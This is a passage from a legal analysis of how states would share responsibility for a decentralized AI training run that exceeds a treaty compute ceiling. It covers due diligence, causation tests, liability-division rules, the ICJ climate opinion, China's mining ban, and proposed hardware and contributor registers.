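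The Court also held that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. D would find it harder to rely on this rule under a promise to "take appropriate measures", because it has promised the measures themselves. A court might find a breach once D had gone an unreasonable time without passing a law, even if no illegal run ever took place.

International judges expect states to take more care when the possible harm is graver, as the ICJ confirmed in its 2025 opinion on climate change. The draft treaty presumes that any run above the ceiling is an attempt at superintelligence, so D could not excuse inaction by calling the model harmless. But the run exceeds the ceiling only modestly, which might affect how expensive and intrusive D's measures had to be.

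### Whether any duty exists without a treaty

Without a compute treaty, a complaint against D would have to rest on customary law. The duty in Corfu Channel concerns "acts contrary to the rights of other States". Mines damage ships, and a mill can pollute a neighbor's water, but training a model only changes numbers on computers whose owners have agreed to it. Other states suffer nothing until someone uses the model, and that use may be harmless. This reasoning would not apply if the network ran on computers its organizers had hijacked in another country.

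A claimant could also invoke the wider duty to prevent significant cross-border harm, which applies even when the activity is lawful. In their national positions, as given in CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, Costa Rica extends this duty to non-physical harm, and Norway applies due diligence to hazardous activities of any nature. If D had good evidence that a run on its territory would produce a model able to design weapons, this argument would deserve serious consideration.

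A claim based on transboundary harm would probably fail for an ordinary run. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing such harm cover only harm from an activity's physical consequences. Any harm would also depend on what strangers later did with the published model, perhaps after training it further. State F, which hosts 4 percent of the run and never joined the treaty, would therefore owe other states very little. F would arguably owe more if it knowingly let a treaty state's ministry use machines in F to break the limit, because the ministry's conduct would violate the other parties' rights.

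States disagree about whether due diligence is a binding duty even for hacking, where the victims are obvious. CCDCOE treats it as binding for cyber operations and lists twelve states that share this view, including France, Germany and Japan. The African Union took the same position in 2024. Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States have said that the duty is not established, and Canada is still studying it.

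Israel argues that a government usually controls or at least oversees a polluting power plant, whereas computer networks are mostly private and decentralized. This argument applies directly to open training networks. Supporters of a due diligence rule reply that the standard already accounts for capacity, so it requires little of a state with limited means to act. The disagreement is also narrower than it appears, since the United States accepts that a state must take reasonable steps once another state notifies it of harmful activity. Coco and de Souza Dias, in *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, argue that states already have a patchwork of duties to protect others from harmful cyber operations, whether or not they agree on a single rule.

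The first edition of the *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013), which an international group of experts wrote at CCDCOE's invitation, has a separate rule that being "routed through a State" is not enough to attribute a cyber operation to that state. The second edition, from 2017, accepts that a state on the route may have to act, but only if it knows about a sufficiently harmful operation and can feasibly end it. Australia and Norway also apply the duty to act to operations that merely pass through a state.

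D is in a weaker position than a state on the route, because its contributors do some of the training. A seventh state that hosted only the storage servers through which updates pass would be more like a state on the route. No training would take place there, so the strict treaty wording would not apply to it. Under the milder wording, it might still have to close the storage accounts if it knew what they were for.

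### What D could find out

Open runs are rarely secret, because organizers advertise for contributors. D could see from public blockchain records that the run was approaching the ceiling, but not whether anyone in D was taking part. This general knowledge would give D a reason to make inquiries, but D would have to identify a particular person or machine before it could issue an order to stop.

How easily D could find contributors depends on their hardware. D's share requires 15.6 H100-equivalents of computing power. A single server with eight B200 chips, the minimum that Covenant AI expected of each contributor, provides about 18. Roughly ninety high-end gaming cards in ninety homes could also supply D's share.

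The server would be easy to notice because it costs several hundred thousand dollars and probably stands in a commercial data center, where somebody signed a contract for it. It also exceeds the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents for undeclared clusters, so D should already have it on a list. If D had never compiled the list, it would be unaware of the server because of its own neglect.

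Neither the gaming cards nor the server would stand out in a power company's records. Each card uses up to about 450 watts, much less than an electric kettle, and an evening of video games produces a similar meter reading. The server uses only about 14 kilowatts at full load, slightly more than a home charger for an electric car. A state would find it hard to justify inspecting every home with a high electricity bill.

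Internet traffic is more informative but easy to disguise. Kryś and colleagues suggest that regulators might detect a split-up training run from the amount of data a group of chips exchanges and the internet addresses it contacts. Cloud companies would have to share this information with one another, which requires identity checks that are developing too slowly. In the INTELLECT-1 run, sites synchronized only once every 38 minutes, and organizers could lengthen or vary the interval to hide the traffic pattern.

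D could also trace some contributors through payments. Contributors who sell their tokens for ordinary money often use an exchange that has to identify its customers, and D could order any exchange on its territory to name the owner of an account. This would identify people who cash out under their own names, but not unpaid volunteers, and probably only after some of the training was complete.

The coordinator might be the quickest source. If it recorded contributors' internet addresses, as Pluralis did, B could order it to hand them over and then pass the addresses in D to D's government. Some addresses would show the wrong location, because contributors can use relay servers abroad. For a run like Covenant-72B, B might have to ask the storage company for its connection records.

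Governments that accept a duty to act against hacking from their territory have tried to define what a state "should have known". According to CCDCOE, Norway asks whether the state would have become aware in the normal course of events. This is easier to show for well-known malicious software than for new and sophisticated tools. New Zealand would require actual knowledge. Austria, the Czech Republic and Norway agree that a state does not have to monitor everything on its networks. A court that applied Norway's test would probably find that D should have known about the server, but not about the gaming cards.

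### What D could order

D has full legal power over the machines on its territory. It could order a contributor to disconnect, fine one who refused or seize the chips. It could tell a cloud company to suspend a customer, which takes minutes once the company has identified the right account. It could also order internet providers to block the addresses from which contributors download updates. If a large company like Cloudflare hosts the files, this may also block thousands of unrelated websites that use the same servers.

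These powers require domestic law. Without a statute, D's police might have no authority over someone who lends out a graphics card, but that gap would not excuse D, because under international law a state cannot justify breaking a treaty by citing its own law. In Pulp Mills, the first part of diligence was to adopt appropriate rules.

D could not give orders to the company in B or to contributors in A. In Bosnian Genocide, the ICJ noted that a state may act only within the bounds of international law. D could still ask B to act. B's duty is more demanding, because an order to the coordinator to change the run's settings or shut down its central machines might affect all six states at once.

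Human rights limit what counts as reasonable. Austria and the Czech Republic say that due diligence does not excuse human rights violations. D would not have to search private homes without specific grounds, even if random searches would find more contributors. Resources matter too, and the African Union would consider a state's technical abilities and finances when deciding what the state could have known. A small country with no specialist regulator would therefore have to do less than the United States, but it could still pass a law and reply to correspondence.

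### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

China has already tried to remove many privately owned computers from an open network, Bitcoin. Bitcoin miners run specialized machines that compete to add entries to a blockchain and earn new coins. In May 2021, a State Council committee called for a crackdown on mining. Within weeks, several provinces ordered miners to close, and Sichuan told power companies to disconnect them. In September, national agencies issued notices against cryptocurrency mining and trading.

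The best-known estimates of the effect come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research institute at the University of Cambridge.

| Month | China's estimated share of Bitcoin mining (percent) |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | About 75 |
| April 2021 | 46 |
| July 2021 | 0 |
| September 2021 | 22 |
| January 2022 | 21 |

China's share had been falling before the ban, so the ban does not explain the whole decline since 2019. The reported share of zero for July is also hard to believe, since an industry of that size could hardly have vanished and then regained a fifth of the world market in two months. Cambridge's researchers thought many miners had probably kept working in secret, hidden behind foreign relay servers.

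This could happen because of how Cambridge collected the data. Most miners join pools, which combine their computing power and share the rewards. Several pools gave Cambridge totals by country, based on their members' internet addresses. A miner in Sichuan who connected through a server in Germany would appear to be in Germany. The participating pools also represented less than half of the network's computing power, and their members may not have been typical. The figures are therefore good evidence of a large change in 2021, but not of exactly how much mining survived.

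Other evidence confirms that the ban shut down many machines. The whole Bitcoin network lost roughly half its computing power between May and July 2021. It recovered by about the end of the year, as operators moved equipment to other countries or bought new machines there. China could greatly reduce mining on its own territory but could not stop the network.

If China had promised in a treaty that no mining would take place under its jurisdiction, the surviving fifth would have put it in breach. If it had instead promised to take appropriate measures, its orders to provinces and power companies would have been strong evidence that it complied, at least if it kept pursuing the miners it could find.

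Bitcoin mining was easier to police than AI training is likely to be. A Bitcoin mining machine has only one use, so finding a warehouse full of them comes close to proving the offense. The machines are loud and run day and night, and their owners clustered around a few coal fields and hydroelectric dams where electricity was cheapest. In the spring of 2021, China's miners were consuming several gigawatts. The B200 server that could supply D's entire share of the training run uses less than a hundred-thousandth of that. Graphics cards also have many lawful uses, so inspectors would have to examine the software or the network traffic to learn what one was doing.

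AI training is easier to police than mining in other respects. The most efficient chips are expensive and come from a few manufacturers, and training requires computers to exchange large files more often than mining does. A government that concentrated on data centers might remove most of a network like Covenant-72B from its territory. A network of gaming cards in private homes would be much harder to remove, even for China.

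### Measures for a diligent state

To meet the milder treaty wording, D would need a law that bans contributing to a run above the limit and lets an agency order machines offline. The agency should monitor the large open runs that advertise publicly, which one or two trained employees could do. D should require data centers and cloud companies to know who rents servers powerful enough to contribute meaningfully to a run, and to report customers who join an unapproved one. It should also publish a contact point for warnings from other governments, investigate those warnings promptly and tell the other states what it finds.

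Suppose B writes to D on day 60, gives the address of a data center and identifies the customer. D now has actual knowledge of a serious risk and an easy way to reduce it. If D suspends the customer within a few days, it has probably done enough, even though the run continues elsewhere and passes the ceiling on schedule. If D ignores the letter, it is probably in breach from the day the run passes the ceiling. The United States would have little reason to object to that result, since it already accepts that a state given notice should take reasonable steps.

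Without the letter, the outcome depends on who the contributors are. A government that never asked its data centers about large AI servers would struggle to explain why it missed one. If the contributors were ninety people at home, the government would probably escape responsibility, because it had no actual knowledge, reasonable checks would not have given it any, and the complaining state would bear the burden of proof. That state could rely on circumstantial evidence, as Britain did, but it would need facts from which a court could infer knowledge, and the run's public blockchain would not provide them.

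Under Corfu Channel, other states may ask D for an explanation, and D could not simply reply that it knew nothing. It may have to describe its inquiries and their results. An honest account of reasonable but unsuccessful inquiries would normally satisfy the milder wording. D would still be in breach under the strict wording, but the complaining state would have to prove that some of the machines were in D, which may be no easier for foreign investigators than for D's own police.

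## When many states each host a small part

If State D is in breach because it ignored a warning about its contributors, States A, B, C and E may be in breach for the same reason. D's contributors performed only a tenth of the example run's 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so it matters whether D is responsible only for its own failure or for the whole run. Under the general rule, which the International Law Commission calls independent responsibility, each state is responsible for its own conduct, judged by its own obligations. Two of the Commission's 2001 Articles deal with states that act together, but neither fits a network of private contributors well.

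### Several states and one wrongful act

Article 47 allows an injured state to pursue any of the states responsible for the same wrongful act. Each responsible state's liability is not reduced because others are also responsible, but the injured state cannot recover more than it lost.

The Commission has in mind states that carry out an operation jointly, or that act through a common body such as an authority managing a boundary river. For example, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were jointly responsible for administering the Pacific island of Nauru, and Nauru later sued Australia alone. Australia objected that Nauru had to sue all three. The ICJ rejected the objection but left open whether Australia would owe compensation for all of the damage or only part of it. Australia then agreed to settle by paying an amount equal to Nauru's full claim, and the other two governments later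 agreed to contribute.

If A to E had created a joint agency to train the model, Article 47 would apply in the same way. In the example, however, each government separately failed to control the contributors on its own territory. These are five omissions by five sets of officials, even though they all concern the same training run.

In its commentary, the Commission places this kind of situation outside Article 47. When several states separately discharge pollutants into a river, each is responsible for its own conduct. Similarly, in Corfu Channel, Yugoslavia had apparently laid the mines, but nobody suggested that this reduced Albania's responsibility for failing to warn the British ships. D therefore could not excuse its failure by pointing out that A hosted four times as much of the run.

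A claimant also cannot easily combine the five omissions into one breach, because Article 15 combines a series of acts only when a single state commits them. If a ministry in A had performed the whole run, A's breach would arguably date from the first day of training rather than day 75, when the total passed the ceiling. Negotiators who wanted a single breach could write a treaty provision in which the parties collectively promise to ensure that no run exceeds the ceiling.

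### Helping another state break the limit

Under Article 16, a state is responsible if it knowingly helps another state commit a wrongful act. The Commission also requires the helping state to intend to facilitate that act. The help need not be essential, but it must contribute significantly to the act. The act must also be one that would be wrongful if the helping state committed it.

These conditions would be met if A's army trained a model above the ceiling and D, knowing this, lent the army a government data center to speed up the work. States have made similar complaints about military bases. Libya held the United Kingdom partly responsible for the American bombing of Tripoli in 1986 because some of the aircraft had taken off from British bases. The United Kingdom replied that the raid was lawful self-defense, so there was no wrongful act to assist.

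In the six-state run, D's contributors help a private network, and none of the states is training the model. D does not assist A by failing to look for contributors on its own territory. Even if that failure counted as assistance, ignorance or carelessness would not meet the Commission's requirement of intent.

Article 16 also does not cover F, because F never accepted the limit and could lawfully exceed it. This weakens the argument that F would owe other states something if it knowingly let a treaty state's ministry use machines in F. In the Commission's view, a state is not bound by another state's obligations to third states.

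### The 2020 Guiding Principles

In *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law*, Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and other international lawyers (2020) propose 15 principles intended to fill the gap between the two articles. Under Principle 4, states share responsibility when their separate wrongful acts contribute, even cumulatively, to an indivisible injury, meaning one that cannot be split into parts that each state caused. Five governments that separately failed to control their contributors would fit Principle 4 much better than Article 47.

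Under Principle 10, each state must make full reparation unless its contribution was negligible. Principle 12 lets a state that has paid in full recover money from the others, but gives no formula for dividing the amount. Principle 6 also relaxes the test for aid by requiring only that the helping state should have known the circumstances.

A compute limit may nevertheless fall outside this scheme. Nollkaemper and colleagues define injury as material or non-material damage and exclude "legal injury", the wrong inherent in any breach of international law. If the five states allow a run to reach 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and nobody ever misuses the model, the other parties may have suffered no injury beyond the breach itself. Each state would still be responsible for its own breach, but there would be no indivisible injury for which they could share responsibility.

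The Principles are not binding. The drafters say they sometimes offer novel interpretations, and they do not separate existing law from their own development of it. Gasbarri (2020), in *On the Benefit of Reinventing the Wheel*, focuses on the principle about a single wrongful act and argues that the drafters make the law more complex than it already is. This criticism matters less for open training runs, where the acts are separate anyway. Chimni (2020), in *The articles on state responsibility and the guiding principles of shared responsibility*, writes from the perspective of third-world approaches to international law and traces the Principles' limitations to the drafters' failure to contest the Commission's 2001 Articles.

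Under Principle 5, a defense available to one state does not in itself excuse the others, so A would remain responsible even if D successfully pleaded force majeure. *Shared Non-responsibility in International Law*, another response to the Principles, examines whether this rule is justifiable.

Finding a court is a further obstacle. According to Nollkaemper's *Unravelling a Paradox of Shared Responsibility*, the rules of responsibility increasingly accommodate several wrongdoers, but international adjudication has not kept up. A claimant with a case against five host states might find a court with jurisdiction over only one or two.

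### Which contributions made the difference

Lawyers often test causation by asking whether an event would have happened "but for" someone's conduct. Applying this test to the example run means subtracting each state's share in turn, assuming that the run still ends after ninety days and nobody replaces the missing processors.

| State whose share is removed | Remaining total (FLOP) | Still above the ceiling? |
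|---|---|---|
| A | 7.2 × 10²³ | No |
| B | 9.0 × 10²³ | No |
| C | 1.02 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| D | 1.08 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| E | 1.128 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| F | 1.152 × 10²⁴ | Yes |

On this test, only A and B caused the run to exceed the ceiling. The run exceeded it by 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and C's contributors supplied 1.8 × 10²³, slightly too little for C to count as a cause. But contributors in C and D together supplied as much as those in B, so the run would also have stayed below the ceiling if C and D had both acted.

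Under this test, a run can grow so large that no single state's machines count as having caused the excess. If the network had continued to 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the same national shares, the violation would have been more than three times as large, but removing A's share would still have left 1.02 × 10²⁴, which is over the limit. Organizers could get the same result by spreading the original run evenly over ten states, because removing any one state would leave 1.08 × 10²⁴.

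The assumption about replacements is also doubtful, because Covenant AI kept spare contributors to fill such gaps. Even without replacements, the network could have trained for longer after losing A's processors, reaching the ceiling on day 125 instead of day 75. Only B had another way to make a difference, because an order to the coordinating company might have ended the run everywhere.

A looser test is whether a state's contribution was a necessary part of at least one combination large enough to exceed the ceiling. Every state passes this test. F passes, for example, because A, B, C and F together supplied 84 percent of the run, or 1.008 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and without F the other three would have stayed below the ceiling. The two tests therefore give opposite results for the four smaller hosts.

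A court may not need either test to find a breach. The ICJ's climate opinion, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (United Nations, 2025), confirms that responsibility does not depend on damage. Causation matters when another state claims reparation for a loss. D could therefore be in breach for ignoring B's letter but would have a much better defense against a claim for money, since the run would have exceeded the ceiling anyway.

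### What the climate opinion adds

The UN General Assembly asked the ICJ what states must do about climate change and what follows if they cause significant harm. The Court's advisory opinion of July 23, 2025, is not binding, but it is the closest precedent for the six-state run because greenhouse gases come mostly from private activity in many countries.

Some governments argued that private emissions were not attributable to states. The Court replied that the question of attribution does not arise when the complaint is that a state failed to regulate private actors with due diligence. The wrongful act is the failure to regulate, not the emission. Likewise, D's wrongful act would be its failure to control its contributors.

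The Court also held that states must act even when the harm comes from many sources that are each insignificant alone. They must assess the cumulative effects of the activities under their jurisdiction, and a significant risk may exist even if it is hard to identify any one state's share of responsibility. This would defeat D's argument that 10 percent of one run is too little to require any action, at least if D had promised to take preventive measures.

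The Court found the existing rules adequate for cases of shared responsibility. An injured state may pursue any state whose wrongful act contributed to the damage, without pursuing the others. To obtain compensation, it must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the act and its loss. The Court declined to presume this link or to treat it as impossible to prove. A state may still have to pay even if the damage had other causes.

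Each state's contribution was easier to identify in the Court's case than it would be in the example. Scientists can calculate each country's total emissions, and states have to report theirs under the UN climate convention. An open network's records do not show where the chips are, so the percentages for A to F would be the hardest evidence to obtain.

### Physical harm and an agreed line

Greenhouse gases from every country mix in the same atmosphere, and the Court relied on scientific findings that the risks rise with every increment of warming. One country's emissions therefore do some harm whatever other countries emit. D's 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP has no comparable effect on its own. It counts toward a violation only because it helps train the same model as the other states' computation and because the parties set the ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP. The same run would be lawful under a ceiling of 10²⁵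 FLOP.

The opinion is of limited use to a claimant because the Court relied partly on the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm, which binds all states, while a duty to limit training compute would have to come from the treaty.

But the parties to the Paris Agreement also have an agreed target of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Each party prepares its own plan for reducing emissions, and the Court held that these plans, taken together, must be capable of achieving the agreement's goals. A court can therefore examine whether one party has planned and done enough.

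The draft compute treaty sets a common ceiling for each training run but does not specify what each state must do to keep runs below it. State D cannot know whether it may safely host 5 percent of a run or 10 percent, because that depends on what contributors elsewhere do. A duty to disconnect local contributors before any run passes the ceiling would be easier to apply than a national allowance, because D would only need to know the run's total compute.

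The opinion is more directly useful on which states may complain. The Court considers that states owe the main climate duties to all parties together, because the treaties protect a common interest. A compute limit meant to protect everyone from superintelligence would probably create duties of the same kind. Any party could then demand that D stop its breach, even if the run had not harmed that party, but it could not claim compensation for itself unless it was injured.

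### Four ways to divide the liability

Suppose a stranger uses the published model to attack computers in G, a treaty party that hosts no part of the run, and causes $100 million of damage. All five host states in the treaty breached their duties. G would first have to prove that the breaches caused the damage. The host states would reply that the first 10²⁴ FLOP were lawful and that a model trained with exactly that much compute would probably have been just as useful to the attacker. This reply might defeat the claim entirely.

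If G overcame it, the treaty could divide the cost in several ways. The table shows amounts in millions of dollars and uses a minimum share of 10 percent.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | G recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each state liable for the whole | Up to 100 | Up to 100 | Up to 100 | Up to 100 | Up to 100 | 100 |
| Liability by share | 40 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 6 | 96 |
| Liability only above a minimum share | 40 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
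| Liability for the coordinator's state | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Liability for the whole is best for G, which could claim from whichever state is richest or easiest to sue. It also gives even a small host a strong reason to look for contributors and to press B for action. But E could face a bill for $100 million for hosting 6 percent of the run, and its right to recover most of it from the other states might be worth little. Nollkaemper and colleagues would excuse negligible contributions, but the text of Principle 10 gives no figure. Governments with many private processors and little ability to police them might prefer to stay out of the treaty.

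Dividing the cost by share is easier to defend as fair. It would also preserve some incentive for every host to act, though E's would be weak because it might decide that finding a few servers costs more than its expected payment. The rule depends on knowing where the processors are. A state that kept good records would be supplying the evidence used to charge it, and contributors who hid their location behind relay servers could shift part of their host state's share to another country.

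A minimum share would spare small hosts the expense of finding a few machines. But organizers could exploit it by spreading a run over eleven states with about 9 percent each, so that no government would have to pay. Host states would also have a reason to let contributors in until their share approached the threshold. This is the worst of the four rules for open networks, because these networks make dispersal easy.

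Putting the cost on the coordinator's state would give B a strong reason to supervise the company, which can count the run's total and may be able to stop it. A would have no financial reason to act, despite hosting 40 percent of the processors. The company could also move to F before the run began. The rule would be hard to apply to Covenant-72B, where several parties shared control, and could not apply to a run with no coordinator.

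Existing law does not settle which of these rules applies. The International Law Commission neither recognizes nor excludes a general rule that each state is liable for the whole injury. In its climate opinion, the ICJ cites its 2022 judgment on the reparations Uganda owed Congo, where it accepted that courts should in some situations divide responsibility for an injury among those who caused it. When the exact damage is uncertain, a court may in exceptional cases award a single sum that it considers fair. States can also negotiate a special rule, as they did for collisions between space objects.

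In the example, combining liability by share with a separate duty on B to control the company would best match each state's burden to what it could have done. However, G would receive less than full compensation whenever part of a run took place outside the treaty.

### A host outside the treaty

Under liability by share, the missing $4 million is F's 4 percent share. F broke no promise, so neither G nor the five parties could recover that amount from it under the treaty. The parties could agree to cover the gap themselves, which would raise A's payment to about $41.7 million and E's to $6.25 million. If each state were liable for the whole amount, the parties would already bear the risk of not recovering F's share.

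F is a minor host in the example, and the run would exceed the ceiling without it. But if F hosted 20 percent of the same run, the treaty states' combined contribution would be 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and they could argue that the computation within their jurisdiction stayed below the ceiling. The treaty would have to count computation in non-party states toward the run's total to rule out this argument. This would impose no duty on F, but it would require A to E to disconnect their own contributors sooner.

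The parties could also slow the run considerably by acting together. If they disconnected all their contributors on day 60, the run would have used 8 × 10²³ FLOP, and F's existing machines would take another 375 days to reach the ceiling. But contributors might then ship their processors to F or rent new ones there, much as Bitcoin miners moved abroad after China's ban.

The climate opinion is of little use against F. The Court said that a state outside the climate treaties that does not cooperate in an equivalent way must show that its policies satisfy customary law. That burden exists because customary law already requires every state to protect the climate. F has no corresponding duty to respect the compute ceiling, so it bears no such burden.

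### Ending the run and dealing with its results

While the run is still in progress, the most useful remedy is to stop contributing. A state must end a continuing breach whether or not the breach has caused damage, and its treaty duties remain in force after it has broken them. D would have to order its known contributors offline and withdraw any permit or subsidy that breached the treaty. B would have to use its power over the company. Nollkaemper and colleagues would also require each responsible state to ensure that the others stop. For D, that could mean giving the other states the evidence it had found.

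Other parties could also ask for assurances that the breach will not recur. A promise alone would have little value if D had no law against joining an oversized run. D could instead commit to passing such a law, checking the customers of large data centers and answering future warnings within a fixed time.

The model itself is harder to deal with. Restitution means restoring the situation that existed before the wrongful act. If the coordinator has published nothing, B could order it to delete every copy from after day 75 and keep the last copy trained within the limit. The contributors would lose only the unlawful part of their work. This remedy requires saved copies, each with a reliable compute total, and contributors must also delete their own copies from after day 75.

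Once the final weights are public, the host states cannot restore the earlier situation by deleting them. B could make the company remove its files and ask hosting sites to do the same, but people in F and elsewhere might already have copies. The ICJ recognized a similar difficulty with environmental damage, which is often hard to reverse. When restitution is impossible, the responsible states owe compensation for financially assessable damage, but an unused model may not have caused any. A court could still declare the breach unlawful, and the responsible states could apologize.

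The parties could also restrict further training of the model. If the treaty attached the compute count to the parameters, they could publish the model's compute total and a digital fingerprint of its files, so that later developers could not claim to have started from a lawful model. The parties would also have to prohibit further training of the model within their jurisdictions. But anyone who already had the weights could still run the model, and a developer in F could still train it.

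## Registering hardware, contributors and coordinators

To order contributors offline, halt the run and divide the liability in the six-state example, governments would need to know where the processors are, who operates them and who can change or stop the run. They do not routinely collect this information. A treaty could require owners to register large clusters of chips, contributors or their suppliers to declare who is taking part, and coordinators to identify themselves before training begins.

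| | Hardware | Contributors | Coordinators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Owners report to their government, which files with the treaty's technical body | Cloud and rental companies for their customers; paid operators for themselves | Whoever controls the run |
| What they file | Location, type and number of chips, serial numbers, connections | Identity, chips and hours used; for paid operators, also the run and their registration number | Name, an address for legal orders, the controls they hold |
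| Who checks | National inspectors, the technical body and other parties | A national agency, using bills, payments and blockchain records | The coordinator's home state, using the software and the conduct of the run |
| What a state gains | Knowledge of the machines and the ability to shut down known sites | Knowledge of the people and someone to fine for a small part of the run | Someone to give orders to and hold liable for the whole run |

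A state that keeps these registers can no longer claim that it knew nothing about a contributor, so some governments might prefer to keep careless ones. A treaty could rely on the duty to monitor from Pulp Mills and also reward honest record-keeping by treating an accurate register as evidence of due diligence.

### The draft treaty's hardware register

Under the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, governments register the hardware. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each party must find every covered cluster in its jurisdiction, bring it into a declared facility and send the Coalition Technical Body a list of the chips. The party must update the list at least every 90 days, announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days in advance and wait for approval of the transfer. A broken chip counts as working until the technical body certifies its destruction.

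Once declared, a facility must accept continuous monitoring, which may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use. Private owners keep their chips, and large data centers can stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a larger facility and use it remotely.

The limit for a covered cluster is 16 H100-equivalents of computing speed or 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory. Nvidia rates a B200 at about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, against 989 trillion for an H100, so the server with eight B200s that Covenant AI expected of each contributor comes to

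8 × 2,250 / 989 ≈ 18.2 H100-equivalents.

The draft gives a second formula, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824, and the limit for a cluster is 253,184. A server with eight B200s scores 288,000, about 14 percent over the limit. Its chips together have roughly 1,440 gigabytes of memory, so the server is a covered cluster on every measure.

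A home graphics card is far below one H100-equivalent, but the two formulas give different values. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, performs about 165 trillion 16-bit operations per second when it adds up results at the precision usual in training, which makes it 0.17 H100-equivalents under the first formula. The second formula, which comes from American export rules, uses the card's peak rating and gives 0.33. Ninety such cards, enough to supply D's share of the example run, would count as about 15 H100-equivalents under the first formula and 30 under the second. Under either formula, their combined 2,160 gigabytes of memory is enough to make them a covered cluster under the memory limit, if the treaty treats them as one group.

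Under the draft's definition, the chips in an open network form one group, so D would have to move gaming cards from ninety homes to a declared facility. The definition also leaves nobody responsible for registering a network that spans six states, because each party registers only the clusters within its own jurisdiction. Negotiators could solve both problems by limiting the hardware register to chips that share a site or are linked by data center connections, and covering scattered machines through duties on contributors and coordinators.

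The register would give D an address and an owner for the B200 server. The owner may be a data center company that doesn't know about the training run. If a new customer rents the server, the chips and their location stay the same, so the next update to the register may look the same as the last. D would have to learn about the customer from the company or from inspectors at the facility.

### Chip registries, memory limits and lower thresholds

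Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven include a register of chip locations. The exception is a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) also lists chip registries among its measures.

New chips are easier to register than existing ones because only a few companies make the most advanced chips, their memory and the machines needed to manufacture them. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect governments to be able to track new AI chips from the factory to a registered facility, even if a treaty lowers its thresholds. The draft would also create a presumption against selling AI chips to any state outside the treaty, such as F. That would slow the growth of F's computing capacity but not affect chips already there.

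Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, about 78 percent, to the companies that own them. It identified facilities housing only 15 percent, but it looked just for large ones. Between hundreds of thousands and several million chips have no known owner. Satellites can reliably detect data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 H100s. The B200 server uses about 1/700 of that power. For clusters near the draft's limit, a register would have to rely on owners' declarations, sales records and informants.

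Researchers have found through modelling that a cluster-size threshold alone would not be enough to enforce a limit on training compute. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a co-author of the draft treaty, suggests that also limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, as the draft already does, might be enough. If not, he says, governments could lower the permitted cluster size, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic or assign the search to intelligence agencies.

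A lower threshold would cover more owners and make inspections more intrusive. Scher and colleagues already accept that the technical body might have to halve their limit to 8 H100-equivalents. They say finding clusters is probably easy at 10,000 chips, uncertain at 1,000 and potentially quite difficult below 100. They do not require every chip to be registered, partly because they expect few powerful chips to remain unaccounted for once the larger clusters are registered. Instead, governments would make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent.

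Future chips might report their own use. Ansari describes designs that would count a chip's operations and could stop it at a set limit. He cites an estimate that fully developing them would take 18 months to four years, and deploying them widely another four. If development started in late 2026, wide deployment would take until 2032 at the earliest. A treaty that came into force sooner would have to rely on people to file accurate reports.

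### Identity checks by cloud and rental companies

When a contributor rents its processors, the cloud company is best placed to identify that contributor. To bill customers, cloud companies already record which chips each one uses, for how long and with how much network traffic. They could also verify who the customer is, who ultimately owns it and why it wants the chips. Ansari considers such checks feasible in the near term, but only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include them.

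An executive order of October 2023 directed the US Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers. The department had only proposed the rule when Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so Ansari is generous in treating it as a functioning precedent. The order also provided for reports on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 101,000 H100-equivalents and more than 6,000 times the draft treaty's limit.

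A treaty could require companies to report only customers who use a large amount of computation. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which companies would add up each customer's chip-hours without examining its data or code. Which customers they reported would depend heavily on the threshold. At the efficiency assumed for the example run, a server with eight B200s would perform 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP in ninety days. D would learn about the customer using it in the first week if the threshold were 10²² FLOP, but companies would never report the customer if the threshold were the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴. A single high-end gaming card would take almost two years to reach even 10²² FLOP.

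Customers can divide their work among several companies or countries, so a national agency would have to combine the reports and exchange them with other governments. Companies could also use software that distinguishes AI training from other work. Ansari reports that such software has reached 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. But its accuracy falls when a run is distributed across providers, as open runs usually are, and nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

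These checks would also let D act on what it learns, because a cloud company can suspend a customer almost immediately. The rule should also cover marketplaces where private owners rent out their graphics cards, since the marketplace handles the payments and can close an account. If the customer lives in A but rents a server in D, D could shut down the work and give the customer's name to A, whose authorities can impose a fine.

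### Declarations by paid operators

Contributors who own their machines have no rental company to report them. D could require anyone who earns money by contributing more than a certain amount of computing power to declare their name, address and hardware, the run they contribute to, and their registration number on the run's blockchain. This number would connect an anonymous public record to a person within D's jurisdiction, and for a run like Covenant-72B, it would let D look up that person's scores and earnings.

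The paperwork would be manageable if operators filed once per run. Pluralis-8B had 176 operators, but their machines joined 669 times, so requiring a declaration for every connection would have nearly quadrupled the filings. Covenant-72B had at least 70 registrations worldwide. Exempting operators with less than one H100-equivalent would match the threshold in the draft's commentary for government monitoring of chip sales. The owner of a single gaming card would not have to file, but everyone who met Covenant AI's hardware requirement would.

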